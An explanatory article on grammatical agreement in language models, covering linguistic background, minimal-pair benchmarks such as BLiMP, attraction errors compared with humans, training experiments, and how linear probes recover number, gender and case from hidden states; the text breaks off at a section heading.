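# Agreement in Large Language Models: What Recoverable Grammatical Features Show About Symbolic Structure

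## Grammatical agreement, vector representations and what "symbolic" means

In the English sentence "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb must be singular because its subject, "key", is singular, even though the noun right before the verb, "cabinets", is plural. Linguists call this agreement, the requirement that the form of one word match a grammatical feature of another. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by predicting it, and nobody programs this rule into them. Researchers can still read features such as singular and plural from the lists of numbers that a model computes when making a prediction. Whether this means that the model has anything like the symbols and rules of a grammar is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "having symbols" means.

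### What agrees with what

Corbett, in *Basic agreement terms*, calls the word that determines the form the controller and the word whose form changes the target. In the opening sentence, "key" is the controller and "is" the target. They match in the feature number, whose value here is singular. Corbett describes agreement as information in the "wrong place". In "Mary makes pancakes", the ending of "makes" reflects the fact that there is one Mary, not how often she makes pancakes.

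Besides number, the usual features are person ("I am" against "she is") and gender. English has little gender agreement, but in Italian "the new picture" is *il nuovo quadro* and "the new painting" is *la nuova tela*, with the article and adjective both agreeing with the noun. In Russian, past-tense verbs also agree in gender. *Lampa*, "lamp", is feminine, so "the lamp stood in the corner" uses the feminine verb form *stojala*. Gender can be arbitrary, as it is for "lamp". Number is less so, but it doesn't always match the count. "More than one person has failed this exam", one of Corbett's examples, has a singular verb for at least two people, while "Fewer than two people have failed this exam" has a plural verb for at most one.

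Linguists differ on whether case, which marks a noun's role in the sentence (as "he" and "him" do), is an agreement feature. Corbett assigns it to government, a neighbouring phenomenon in which a verb or preposition requires a certain case of its noun without having that case itself. Wechsler (2021), in *Agreement*, counts case among the features that take part in agreement across languages. Both views fit the German phrase *des guten Mannes*, "of the good man", where the phrase's context determines the noun's genitive case, and the article and adjective match it. A language model could in principle store number and gender word by word, since English nouns usually show their number in their spelling and a Russian noun has the same gender wherever it occurs, but case depends on the noun's role in the particular sentence.

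### Why the nearest noun does not count

In the noun phrase "the key to the cabinets", the head is "key", and "to the cabinets" modifies it. The example comes from *Broken Agreement*, a psychological study of speech errors by Bock and Miller (1991). They state that an English verb agrees with the structurally highest noun phrase that precedes it in its clause, even if another noun is closer.

Any number of words can come between a subject and its verb. "The key to the cabinets in the rooms of the old houses" still takes "is". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) point out in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* that a method that looks back over a fixed number of words will sooner or later miss the subject. The order of the nouns doesn't identify the subject either. Linzen and colleagues built pairs of sentence beginnings like "The toy of the boys" and "The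 toy that the boys", which contain the same nouns in the same order. The next verb after the first belongs to "toy" and is singular ("is broken"), while the next verb after the second belongs to "boys" and is plural ("like").

For this reason linguists treat agreement as evidence that a sentence is a hierarchy of phrases inside phrases, and that grammatical rules operate on the hierarchy. Agreement is one of several such cases. *Structures, Not Strings* (Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues, 2015) gives another, the word "anybody", which needs a negative such as "not". "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is grammatical, but "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody" is not, although "not" comes before "anybody" in both. In the second sentence, "not" is inside the clause that modifies "book", too low in the hierarchy to affect "anybody".

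An attractor is a noun near the verb that is not its subject and differs from it in number, as "cabinets" does in the opening sentence. Researchers look for sentences with attractors because other sentences are poor evidence. From about 1.35 million present-tense verbs in Wikipedia, Linzen and colleagues estimated that the sequence of nouns before the verb, with all other words removed, is enough to determine the verb's number in around 95% of cases. Most subjects are close to their verbs, so a crude rule like "agree with the most recent noun" can give the right number in much ordinary text, but it fails whenever the most recent noun is an attractor.

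People also make attractor errors. Bock and Miller had 40 American undergraduates listen to recorded sentence beginnings, repeat each one aloud as fast as they could, and make up an ending. Of the 800 correctly repeated sentences whose verb showed number, 63 had the wrong number. The two nouns differed in number in 57 of those 63, and 50 of the 57 had a singular subject followed by a plural noun, as in "the key to the cabinets". Lengthening the phrase to "the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets" made no reliable difference. Hardly anyone would conclude that these students lacked the rule, so an occasional "are" after "cabinets" is not enough to show that a language model lacks it.

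### From tokens to hidden states

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model first looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "key" is the same in every sentence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models, each layer updates each vector in two steps. First, attention computes a weight for every token up to the current one and mixes information from those tokens' vectors into the current vector in proportion to the weights. A small neural network then transforms the result. The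 vector a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state, and the next layer takes it as input.

Suppose that each word of "The key to the cabinets" is one token. The model predicts the next word from the top-layer hidden state of the last token, "cabinets". That hidden state began as the vector of a plural noun. For the model to give "is" a higher probability than "are" for the right reason, attention at some layer has to bring in information from "key", three positions back, and the vector has to keep both the singular number of "key" and the plural number of "cabinets".

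The final step is simple enough to write down. The model multiplies the last hidden state *h* by a vector *u* for each token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. For the two candidate verbs this gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{is})}{P(\text{are})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}})$$

so the choice depends on which side of a plane the hidden state falls. Training therefore favours final hidden states in which a weighted sum of the entries separates singular from plural continuations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn that theoretical guarantees derived from this formula cover the last layer only. The formula does not dictate what the hidden states lower down should look like.

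The model's parameters, the numbers that determine all these operations, come from training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern models train on trillions of tokens, and they describe later stages of training that improve instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning. Next-token prediction includes no labels for subjects or plurals, so whatever a model learns about agreement, it learns because that makes the next token easier to predict.

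### Statistical representations and features as directions

Hidden states are statistical in the sense that they are learned from regularities in text, such as which words tend to occur together, and consist of continuous numbers. Two states can therefore be more or less similar, and no entry is labelled "plural". They can still be organized systematically. Millière describes an older kind of model, which gives each word a single vector and learns by predicting a word's neighbours. In the resulting space, the step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", although the two verbs form the past tense differently.

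Parallel steps of this kind are what researchers have in mind when they describe a feature as a direction. With invented numbers and only two dimensions, a model might have these vectors:

| | singular | plural | plural minus singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | [2.0, −1.0] | [2.2, 1.0] | [0.2, 2.0] |
| cabinet | [−1.5, −0.9] | [−1.4, 1.1] | [0.1, 2.0] |

The two differences are nearly the same vector. A weighted sum of the entries in a noun's vector is enough to tell whether the noun is singular or plural. Here the sum is zero times the first entry plus one times the second, and a positive total means plural. A feature we can compute this way is called linearly recoverable. In a real model the weights are spread over many entries, and nobody would spot the feature by looking at them.

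A weighted sum that sorts the words correctly is a weaker finding than a shared direction. If "cabinets" is moved to [3.5, 1.1], the same weights still sort all four words, but the step from "cabinet" to "cabinets" becomes [5.0, 2.0], which points in a quite different direction from the step for "key". *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes these two notions and adds a third, in which the vectors of simple concepts sum to the vector of a composite one. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the stricter definition of a direction, based on differences between pairs that vary in only one respect.

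Results also depend on which words are tested. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" but under 30% on a larger test. In their view, saying that a feature is a direction has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, feature definition and test data are specified.

### Symbols, roles and four tests

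*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes symbolic systems as combining discrete units in structured ways. A symbolic account of agreement has one symbol for singular, another for plural, a notion of subject, and a rule that copies the subject's number onto the verb. The rule doesn't mention particular nouns such as "keys" or "cabinets", so it applies to any noun. McCoy and colleagues analyse such structures into fillers, which are the elements, and roles, which are the positions the elements occupy. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. Pairing a filler with its role is called role–filler binding.

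Adding vectors alone does not achieve binding. McCoy and colleagues take [2.0, −0.3] for "dogs" and [0.6, 1.8] for "jump", which sum to [2.6, 1.5]. Since the order of addition makes no difference, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. The same problem arises with agreement. Suppose a model represents "the key to the cabinets" as the sum of four vectors, one each for the concepts key, cabinet, singular and plural. "The keys to the cabinet" has the same sum, yet the first phrase needs "is" and the second needs "are". A vector can distinguish them if, for example, it has one entry for the subject's number and another for the modifier's. With −1 for singular and +1 for plural, the first phrase would have [−1, 1] and the second [1, −1].

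The claim that a language model has symbolic structure for agreement then splits into four claims, each with its own test.

1. The feature is abstract. Whatever marks "key" as singular in the hidden states also marks "cabinet" and every other singular noun.
2. The feature is bound to a role. The hidden states keep the subject's number apart from the attractor's.
3. The model uses the feature. Its choice of verb depends on that part of the hidden state, so that changing the recorded number changes the verb.
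4. The feature extends to new words and structures, including nouns and constructions that the model has rarely or never met.

Linzen and colleagues referred to the first two when they wrote that predicting a verb's number requires concepts of both number and subjecthood. The third corresponds to a distinction Lee and colleagues draw between forming a representation and using it, since a feature can be present in a hidden state without later computation using it. The fourth comes from an old argument about the mind, which concerns two properties that Griffiths and colleagues call compositionality and productivity. Compositionality makes it odd for someone to understand "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Productivity is the capacity to handle structures never encountered before.

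A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A program might have a single plural direction for all nouns and give the verb the number of the most recent noun. For "the key to the cabinets" it produces "are". Its number feature is abstract, and the program uses it, since reversing the number of "cabinets" would change the verb. It also works with unfamiliar nouns, but it lacks binding. A second program might have memorised thousands of phrases and the verb that follows each. It correctly returns "is" for "the key to the cabinets" and "are" for "the keys to the cabinet", but its entries for "key" and "cabinet" have nothing in common, and it has no answer for a phrase missing from the list.

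The third test catches a less obvious failure. Suppose the hidden states have a reserved place for the subject's number, correctly set to singular, but the model chooses "is" for another reason, such as how often "key" and "is" occur near each other in text. A researcher could read out the subject's number without error, but resetting it to plural would not change the verb.

On the fourth, the reserved places might exist and determine the verb's form, but only in phrases built like "the key to the cabinets". Given "the key that the guards lost", the system might record "guards" as the subject of whatever verb comes next. Or it might have no general way of combining numbers with roles, and instead store one vector for each combination: singular subject, plural subject, singular modifier and plural modifier. McCoy and colleagues consider a similar scheme for whole words and find it unlikely,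 because it would need a separate vector for every word in every position. English number needs only four vectors, which could be enough for sentences with two nouns, but the scheme is harder to sustain for longer and rarer constructions. The test has no sharp pass mark even for people, who struggle with sentences that nest one clause in the middle of another. Griffiths and colleagues report the argument that these failures reflect limited memory, not a lack of the underlying capacity.

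Much of the evidence about agreement in language models concerns whether grammatical features can be recovered from hidden states. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from these states while the model stays unchanged, finds number, gender or case in them. If the probe also succeeds on nouns outside its training set, that bears directly on the first test, whether the feature is abstract. The implications for binding, use and extension are much less clear. Researchers disagree about how far recoverability is evidence for these three and what further evidence would establish them.

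## How well models choose agreeing word forms, and where they fail

A model's choice of verb is easier to test than its hidden states. Researchers use minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ by one word and only one is grammatical, such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50% on average.

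### Why the comparison uses pairs

A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log P(w_1 \dots w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The two sentences share their first five words, so those terms cancel when we subtract one sum from the other. This leaves the difference at the verb, plus any difference the verb makes to the words after it. Some studies compare only the verb, while others compare the whole sentence.

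Comparing unrelated sentences would not work, because a sentence can be improbable for reasons other than grammar. "The sheepdog markets an isometry" is grammatical, but a model may well give it a lower probability than "The keys is on the table". In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) use simple assumptions about how grammar and meaning together produce text to predict that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap heavily unless each sentence is compared with a partner of nearly the same meaning. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this prediction. The difference in probability within a pair also correlated with the difference in people's judgements. A good score therefore means that the model ranks the right form above the wrong one for a given meaning, not that some level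 of probability separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

### From LSTMs to BLiMP

The test in its current form goes back to the 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues. They gave the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences to an LSTM (long short-term memory network) and trained it to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and compresses what it has read into a running state. A transformer can look back at "key" through attention, but an LSTM has to keep the subject's number in that state until the verb arrives. A crude rule gets most ordinary sentences right, so the sentences with attractors were the real test. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, summarizes the result as high accuracy that declined as more nouns stood between subject and verb.

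That network was trained on the agreement task itself, which left open whether learning to predict text would be enough. In 2018 Gulordava and colleagues tested LSTMs trained only to predict the next word. In "the dogs in the park bark", a network might predict "bark" because the word often occurs near "dogs", without representing subject or number. To rule this out, they replaced all the content words of real sentences to make 383 grammatical but nonsensical sentences, in the spirit of Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The LSTMs still predicted the verb's number across intervening nouns.

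BERT is a transformer from Google that learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2019 study by Goldberg found BERT was right on 97% of natural sentences from the 2016 collection and 83% of the nonsense sentences. The 14-point gap suggests that familiar word combinations account for part of its accuracy on ordinary text.

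The best-known collection of minimal pairs is now BLiMP, from 2020. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) describes it as 67 sets of sentences, generated by a program from templates, that cover agreement and other phenomena. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, up to July 2025, and gathered their BLiMP scores. The median score was over 85% for each of the three agreement categories: subject and verb, determiner and noun ("these cabinets"), and words like "herself" with the nouns they refer to. It was below 75% for most categories that involve meaning as well as form, such as quantifiers and the rules for where words like "anybody" can appear. Models did very well on ellipsis, an exception among these categories, possibly because BLiMP includes only easy cases of it.

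These medians combine results from a mix of models. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the model results in the review, and some of the models with BLiMP scores are tiny. Scores rose with model size and with the amount of training text. The best model with complete results, RoBERTa large (2019), matched or beat people in seven of eleven categories. The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to the best current models, which are much larger.

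BLiMP accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has an agreement rule. BLiMP contains only cases that are easy to turn into minimal pairs, and a model can score well on those by using a pattern that usually gives the same answer as the rule. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) notes that accuracy across long distances varied with the particular nouns, verbs and attractors. Sentences in which the rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers are more informative.

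### Nested clauses

In "The keys that the man holds are for his car", one clause sits inside another, so "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Lakretz et al. (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four transformers on sentences of this type. When the inner verb came right after its subject, the models were nearly perfect, and better than people in earlier experiments. When three words separated the two, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance.

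Below-chance accuracy means the models gave the wrong form the higher probability in most cases. In the example, the wrong form "hold" could only match "keys", the one plural noun, which is the subject of a different clause. A general rule for finding subjects should still work when three words are added, so this result looked like strong evidence that the models had no such rule.

Lampinen, whose reply Lappin recounts, objected that the comparison was unfair because the human subjects had received instructions, while the models had received no instructions or examples. Lampinen tested versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 and 70 billion parameters, putting two example sentences before each test item. The smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost all of them. Both models improved with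 eight examples. The two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions in the human experiments. Lampinen's reanalysis, as Millière reports it, also found that even after training, people performed near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

Two sentences are hardly enough to teach English agreement to a model that lacks it, so the prompt must have drawn on something the models had already learned. Still, without the prompt, the models' predictions were systematically wrong. A rule that models apply only after a reminder is weaker than the rule in a grammar book, but people show the same weakness on these sentences.

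### Attraction errors in models and people

Lappin also reports Oh and Linzen's argument that models outperform people on such tasks because they have perfect access to all the earlier text, while human memory is limited. If so, we might expect models to make fewer attraction errors than people, or different ones.

von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, compared eleven transformers with human reading times from a 2009 experiment. Readers slow down at the wrong verb in "The slogan on the poster were designed", but less so if the noun before it is "posters". Such an attraction effect reliably appears in people only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong. With a plural subject or a correct verb, the other noun makes little difference. To compare this profile with the models, the study used surprisal, the negative base-2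 logarithm of a word's probability, which is higher for less expected words and which psychologists treat as a predictor of reading time.

The models did fairly well on sentences with a prepositional phrase, like the one about the slogan. The correct verb had an average surprisal of 5.5 bits and the wrong one 11.3, so the wrong verb was typically more than fifty times less probable. A plural attractor after a singular subject lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits, which made it about five times more probable but still much less probable than the correct one. All eleven models showed this effect. Nine also showed a much weaker attraction effect with plural subjects, which does not appear in the human data.

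The models no longer matched people on relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer wants to promote", where the distracting noun, "marines", comes before the verb's subject, "officer". People show the same pattern here as before, but the models differed from each other and none reproduced it. When the subject was plural, ten of the eleven models even found the correct verb easier if the other noun was singular, although a noun that differs in number should, if anything, make the verb harder.

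On average the models still assigned the correct verb a much higher probability than the incorrect one in relative clauses, with a surprisal of 11.2 bits against 16.5. They failed in that they did not make the mistakes humans make. This bears on whether transformers are good models of human reading, and much less on whether they have an agreement rule. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that the difference between people and models may come from memory, since people retrieve the subject from a limited store and a transformer applies attention to the entire context. They also suggest that where the models did reproduce human attraction errors, they may have learned them from training text, since people make these errors in writing.

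A Russian experiment tested whether models respond to a word's grammatical number or to its visible form. Russian endings mark number and case together, and some forms coincide. The word *kraski* can mean "paints" as a subject, but in *korobka dlja kraski*, "a box for paint", it is a genitive singular. In that phrase, *kraski* should attract a plural verb only if its visible form matters. An earlier study of Russian readers found that form does matter for people. *Of Models and Men* (Bazhukov, Voloshina and colleagues, 2024) tested a Russian BERT and a Russian GPT model on 64 sentences from that study, each in eight versions. The preliminary results suggest that a word's form influences attraction in the models too, perhaps more than its grammatical number does. If so, at least some of the attraction depends on particular word forms and not on an abstract plural.

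### Rare words and unfamiliar pairs

A rule for agreement does not depend on how often a word occurs. Wei and colleagues used this to distinguish three hypotheses about BERT. An ideal symbolic learner would apply the rule to every word equally well. An item-specific learner would memorise which subjects and verbs go together. A third kind of learner, between these two, would have the rule but sometimes misjudge whether a word is singular or plural.

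They trained their own copies of BERT on about 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia so that they could count how often each word occurred in the training data. They tested the model on 23,298 natural sentences and on millions of nonsense sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", built by combining 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames. The table gives the percentage of errors. A pair counts as unseen if its subject and verb each occurred in training but never in the same sentence.

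| | Natural, seen pair | Natural, unseen pair | Nonsense, seen pair | Nonsense, unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the commoner verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Choose the commoner subject–verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

A model that had only memorised pairs would have to guess on new ones and would get about half of them wrong. BERT's error rate on new pairs is far below 50%, which rules out pure memorisation. However, BERT made somewhat more errors on new pairs than on old ones, which an ideal symbolic learner would not do.

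Word frequency had a much larger effect. On nonsense sentences, the error rate was 2.2% when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the reverse was true. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, occurs 102 times as often as "combats", so sentences that need "combats" are hard.

Common words differ from rare ones in many ways, so Wei and colleagues also changed the training text. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back a set number of sentences for each verb form, from 1 to 10,000, and trained a new model each time. Errors fell steadily as the number rose. In further runs they kept the number fixed for one form and varied it for the other. The model made more errors on sentences that needed the fixed form when the other form was more frequent. Since only the counts had changed, frequency was a cause of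 the errors. The experiments don't show how much of this effect persists in current models, which train on far more text.

### New pronouns in German

In German, *der Tierarzt* (a male vet) goes with the pronoun *er*, and *die Tierärztin* (a female vet) goes with *sie*. Some speakers also use gender-neutral pronouns such as *xier* and *en*, with noun forms like *dier Tierarzt\*in*, which are recent and still rare. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) gave seven models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, German sentences like "The vet said that ___ did not work weekends" and compared the probabilities of the four pronouns.

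The models chose pronouns almost perfectly for masculine and feminine nouns. For gender-neutral nouns with no further context, their accuracy was close to zero, even though either of the new pronouns counted as correct. The models could produce a new pronoun when an earlier sentence had used it for the same person.

The near-zero score is weaker evidence against a rule than it looks. Applying a rule that matches pronoun to noun requires knowing which pronouns exist and which gender they have, so a German speaker who had never met *xier* would not produce it either. The models' errors on items with distractions are more revealing. When Mewes and colleagues inserted sentences about another person who used a different pronoun, accuracy dropped sharply for all pronouns, including *er* and *sie*. In most of the errors, the model repeated the other person's pronoun, although the noun right before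 the gap showed the correct gender. Human annotators filled in 600 of the items without error. Pronoun agreement is less strict than verb agreement, since "the vet said that he did not work weekends" is grammatical if "he" is someone else. The errors could therefore come from losing track of who is meant rather than from faulty gender agreement.

### Which rule a network learns from ambiguous data

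The text used to train a language model includes sentences that show directly that verbs agree with subjects and not with the nearest noun. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) tested what networks learn without such evidence. The networks had to turn past-tense sentences into the present tense, such as "my yak swam" into "my yak swims". English past-tense verbs (apart from "was" and "were") look the same in the singular and plural, so the network has to work out the number from the rest of the sentence. In the training examples, the rules "agree with the subject" and "agree with the most recent noun" always give the same answer. In the test sentences they give different answers. For "My newt near the elephants ran", the first rule gives "runs" and the second gives "run". A network whose architecture followed the sentence's tree structure tended to make the verb agree with the subject.

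Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, ran the same test on small transformers, which have no built-in tree structure. Like ordinary recurrent networks, the transformers consistently chose the most recent noun. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed on grammar benchmarks mainly because of their huge training sets, not because their architecture is biased towards hierarchical rules.

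The training objective also mattered. Petty and Frank had trained their networks to produce an output sentence from an input sentence, so only errors in the output counted, whereas a language model has to predict every word, including those of the input. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on ambiguous data for several grammatical tasks. Only language modelling consistently led networks to learn the hierarchical rule. On the change of tense, it averaged about 75% over five runs with different random starting values, and some runs reached 100%. The input–output objective also scored well on this task, but Ahuja and colleagues suspect that it did so without the hierarchical rule, and it did much worse on the other tasks.

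They argue that the recent-noun rule is simpler only if the network just has to choose the verb. If it has to account for whole sentences, a hierarchical grammar, which nests phrases inside phrases, can be simpler. They compared hierarchical and linear grammars for a set of agreement sentences, scoring each on its simplicity and its fit to the data. The hierarchical grammars usually scored better. In one case where a linear grammar scored better, the transformers did not learn the hierarchical rule.

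The mix of training sentences also affects agreement. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied the share of training sentences with a clause inside the subject, like "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", and trained a model from each of 50 random starting points. All the models were perfect on sentences like those in training. When only 5% of the training sentences had such a clause, most models did worse than chance on test sentences with a misleading noun in a prepositional phrase. When the share was 50%, most succeeded on both prepositional phrases and clauses. But in the related task of turning statements into questions, models trained on the same mixture from different starting points could settle on opposite rules, and some kept switching between them during training.

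Statistics about particular words can also point a network to the subject. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, start from the fact that "dog" occurs with "barks" much more often than "couch" does. In "the dog on the couch barks", this hints that the verb belongs with "dog", even though both nouns are singular and either rule gives the right form. They trained small transformers on artificial English with 40 nouns and 40 verbs, in which all nouns in a sentence had the same number. A single parameter α determined how predictable a verb's subjects were. The probability of a verb's *r*-th most common subject was proportional to

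$$\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

At α = 0 all the permitted subjects are equally likely. At α = 1.4 the second most common subject is about 38% as likely as the first, and the third about 21%. The hardest test combined subject–verb pairs absent from the training data with attractors of the other number. With a low α, the attractors misled the networks. With a high α, the networks had tied verbs too closely to their usual subjects and failed on new pairs. Around α = 1.4 they were nearly perfect.

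Hobbs and McCoy then measured 2.8 million subject–verb pairs in recorded speech to children and found a best fit of α = 1.43. They decline to draw strong conclusions from this because their artificial language is much simpler than real speech. In their networks, learning which words go together led to a rule that also worked for words that had never appeared together, although such knowledge is often treated as the alternative to having a rule.

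Training studies can show whether a model learns broad classes or facts about single words first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, through many stages of its training. They compared classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving ("give", "sell") and verbs of motion ("go", "walk"), which call for different nouns after "to". GPT-2's predictions began to separate these two classes about 50 training steps before they separated verbs within a class. For the other pair, verbs like "speak" and "meet" against verbs like "spray" and "load", both kinds of separation began together. Differences between individual verbs did not come first in either case, though they did in a simple baseline that counted word combinations. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language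 models*, got a similar result with an artificial grammar that had nested categories. Their transformer had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

Neither study tested agreement. If singular and plural nouns behave like these categories, a model would form the two classes early and then spend much of its training learning which class each word belongs to. That would fit BERT's good results on unseen pairs and poor results on rare verbs, but none of these studies tracked grammatical number through training in this way.

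### Why the choice of verb is not enough

Two models can choose the same verbs for different reasons, as the suspected shortcut behind Ahuja and colleagues' good score illustrates. A single model can also contain two rules. In the question task, Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that gave the hierarchical answer 30% of the time and searched for subsets of its attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer, that could do the task with the rest switched off. One subset gave the hierarchical answer every time, and another never did. The 30% score alone did not reveal that the model contained a complete version of each rule.

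An agreement error can also have several causes. If BERT produces "the dog run", it may have taken "run" for a singular form, picked the wrong subject, or represented the number of both words correctly but still favoured "run" because it is so common. Wei and colleagues separated these explanations by training probes on BERT's hidden states. For rare verbs, the hidden states often failed to show whether the form was singular or plural, which accounted for much of the error. For verbs with one very common form, number was as easy to read from the hidden states as for other verbs, but BERT still chose the common form.

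## Reading agreement features out of hidden states with probes

Wei and colleagues used probes to find out why BERT chose the wrong verb. Other researchers have built probes for number, gender, case and agreement errors, in models from LSTMs to transformers with billions of parameters.

### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's tenth layer records that a noun is plural. We run the model on a few thousand sentences and save the tenth-layer hidden state of one noun from each. If the noun has several tokens, researchers usually keep the last token's state. We then label each state 1 if the noun is plural and 0 if it is singular. The labels typically come from a treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences.

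The only numbers left to find belong to the probe: one weight for each entry of the hidden state, which together form a vector *w*, and a constant *b*. The probe's estimate that the state *h* comes from a plural noun is

$$p(\text{plural}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, and a score of zero into 0.5. For example, if states have only two entries, *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0, then the state (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The function σ turns this into 0.88, so the probe predicts plural. The state (−1, −0.5) scores −1.0, which σ turns into 0.27, so the probe predicts singular.

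Training finds the weights by correcting errors. Suppose the state (1, −0.5) comes from a singular noun. Its score is 0.2, so the probe's estimate is 0.55, which is on the wrong side. Logistic regression, the most common method, multiplies the state by the error (0.55 − 0) and a step size, and subtracts the result from *w*. It also subtracts the error times the step size from *b*. With a step size of 1, *w* becomes (0.05, 1.07) and *b* becomes −0.55. The estimate for this state drops to 0.26, and the other two states stay on their correct sides. Real training repeats this over thousands of states, with smaller steps.

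An even simpler method is to average the states of all plural nouns, average the states of all singular nouns, and use the difference as *w*. Several of the studies below do this because it leaves the probe almost no room to learn anything of its own.

### Why the probe is linear and the test words are new

A more powerful probe can compute the answer itself. Imagine a hidden state with two entries. The first is +1 if the word ends in "-s" and −1 if it does not. The second is +1 if the ending is a reliable guide to the word's number and −1 if it is misleading. This gives (1, 1) for "keys", (−1, 1) for "key", (1, −1) for "lens" and (−1, −1) for "children". A word is plural exactly when its two entries have the same sign, but no weighted sum of the entries plus a constant *b* is positive for both plurals and negative for both singulars. The scores of "keys" and "children" add up to 2*b*, so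 *b* would have to be positive. The scores of "key" and "lens" also add up to 2*b*, so *b* would have to be negative. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to multiply the two entries and would get all four words right, but then the probe would have computed the number from information the model supplied.

If a linear probe can read a word's grammatical number from a hidden state, the number is available in a form that the next layer could pick up in one step, since a layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state's entries. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Rocchetti and Ferrara point out in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, the information may be absent, or present in a more complex form.

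Linear probes can still memorise. A hidden state in an eight-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3.1 has 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,096 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of a few thousand states, even a random one. If "keys" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the probe may have learned only where the states of "keys" lie, and its accuracy would not show that "keys" and "dogs" have anything in common. If the test words never occurred in training, the probe can succeed only through something that plural words share. The test sentences should be new as well, because a hidden state also contains information from the surrounding words, and "these" in front of a noun reveals its number whatever the noun is.

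### What the labels stand for

Probes for agreement predict three things, and high accuracy means something different for each. The ungrammatical beginning "The key to the cabinets are" is an example where the three differ.

| What the probe predicts | State taken at | Correct answer | Test for symbolic structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word's own number | "cabinets" | plural | abstraction |
| The number the coming verb needs | "cabinets" | singular | binding to a role |
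| Whether agreement has been violated | "are" | violated | binding, indirectly; extension, if the probe works on new constructions |

A probe can predict a word's own number without information about which noun is the subject, so success on unfamiliar nouns is evidence only for an abstract number feature. In "the key to the cabinets", a probe can predict the coming verb's number from the hidden state at "cabinets" only if the model has carried over information from "key". Full evidence of binding would require decoding both numbers from that state, plural for "cabinets" and singular for the verb.

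A probe trained to detect agreement violations gives "the key are" and "the keys is" the same label, so it cannot show how a model represents singular and plural. It provides evidence about binding only because the model must somehow have compared the verb with the right noun. None of the three kinds of probe can show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, because the probe is not part of the model.

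### Number, gender and case in 42 languages

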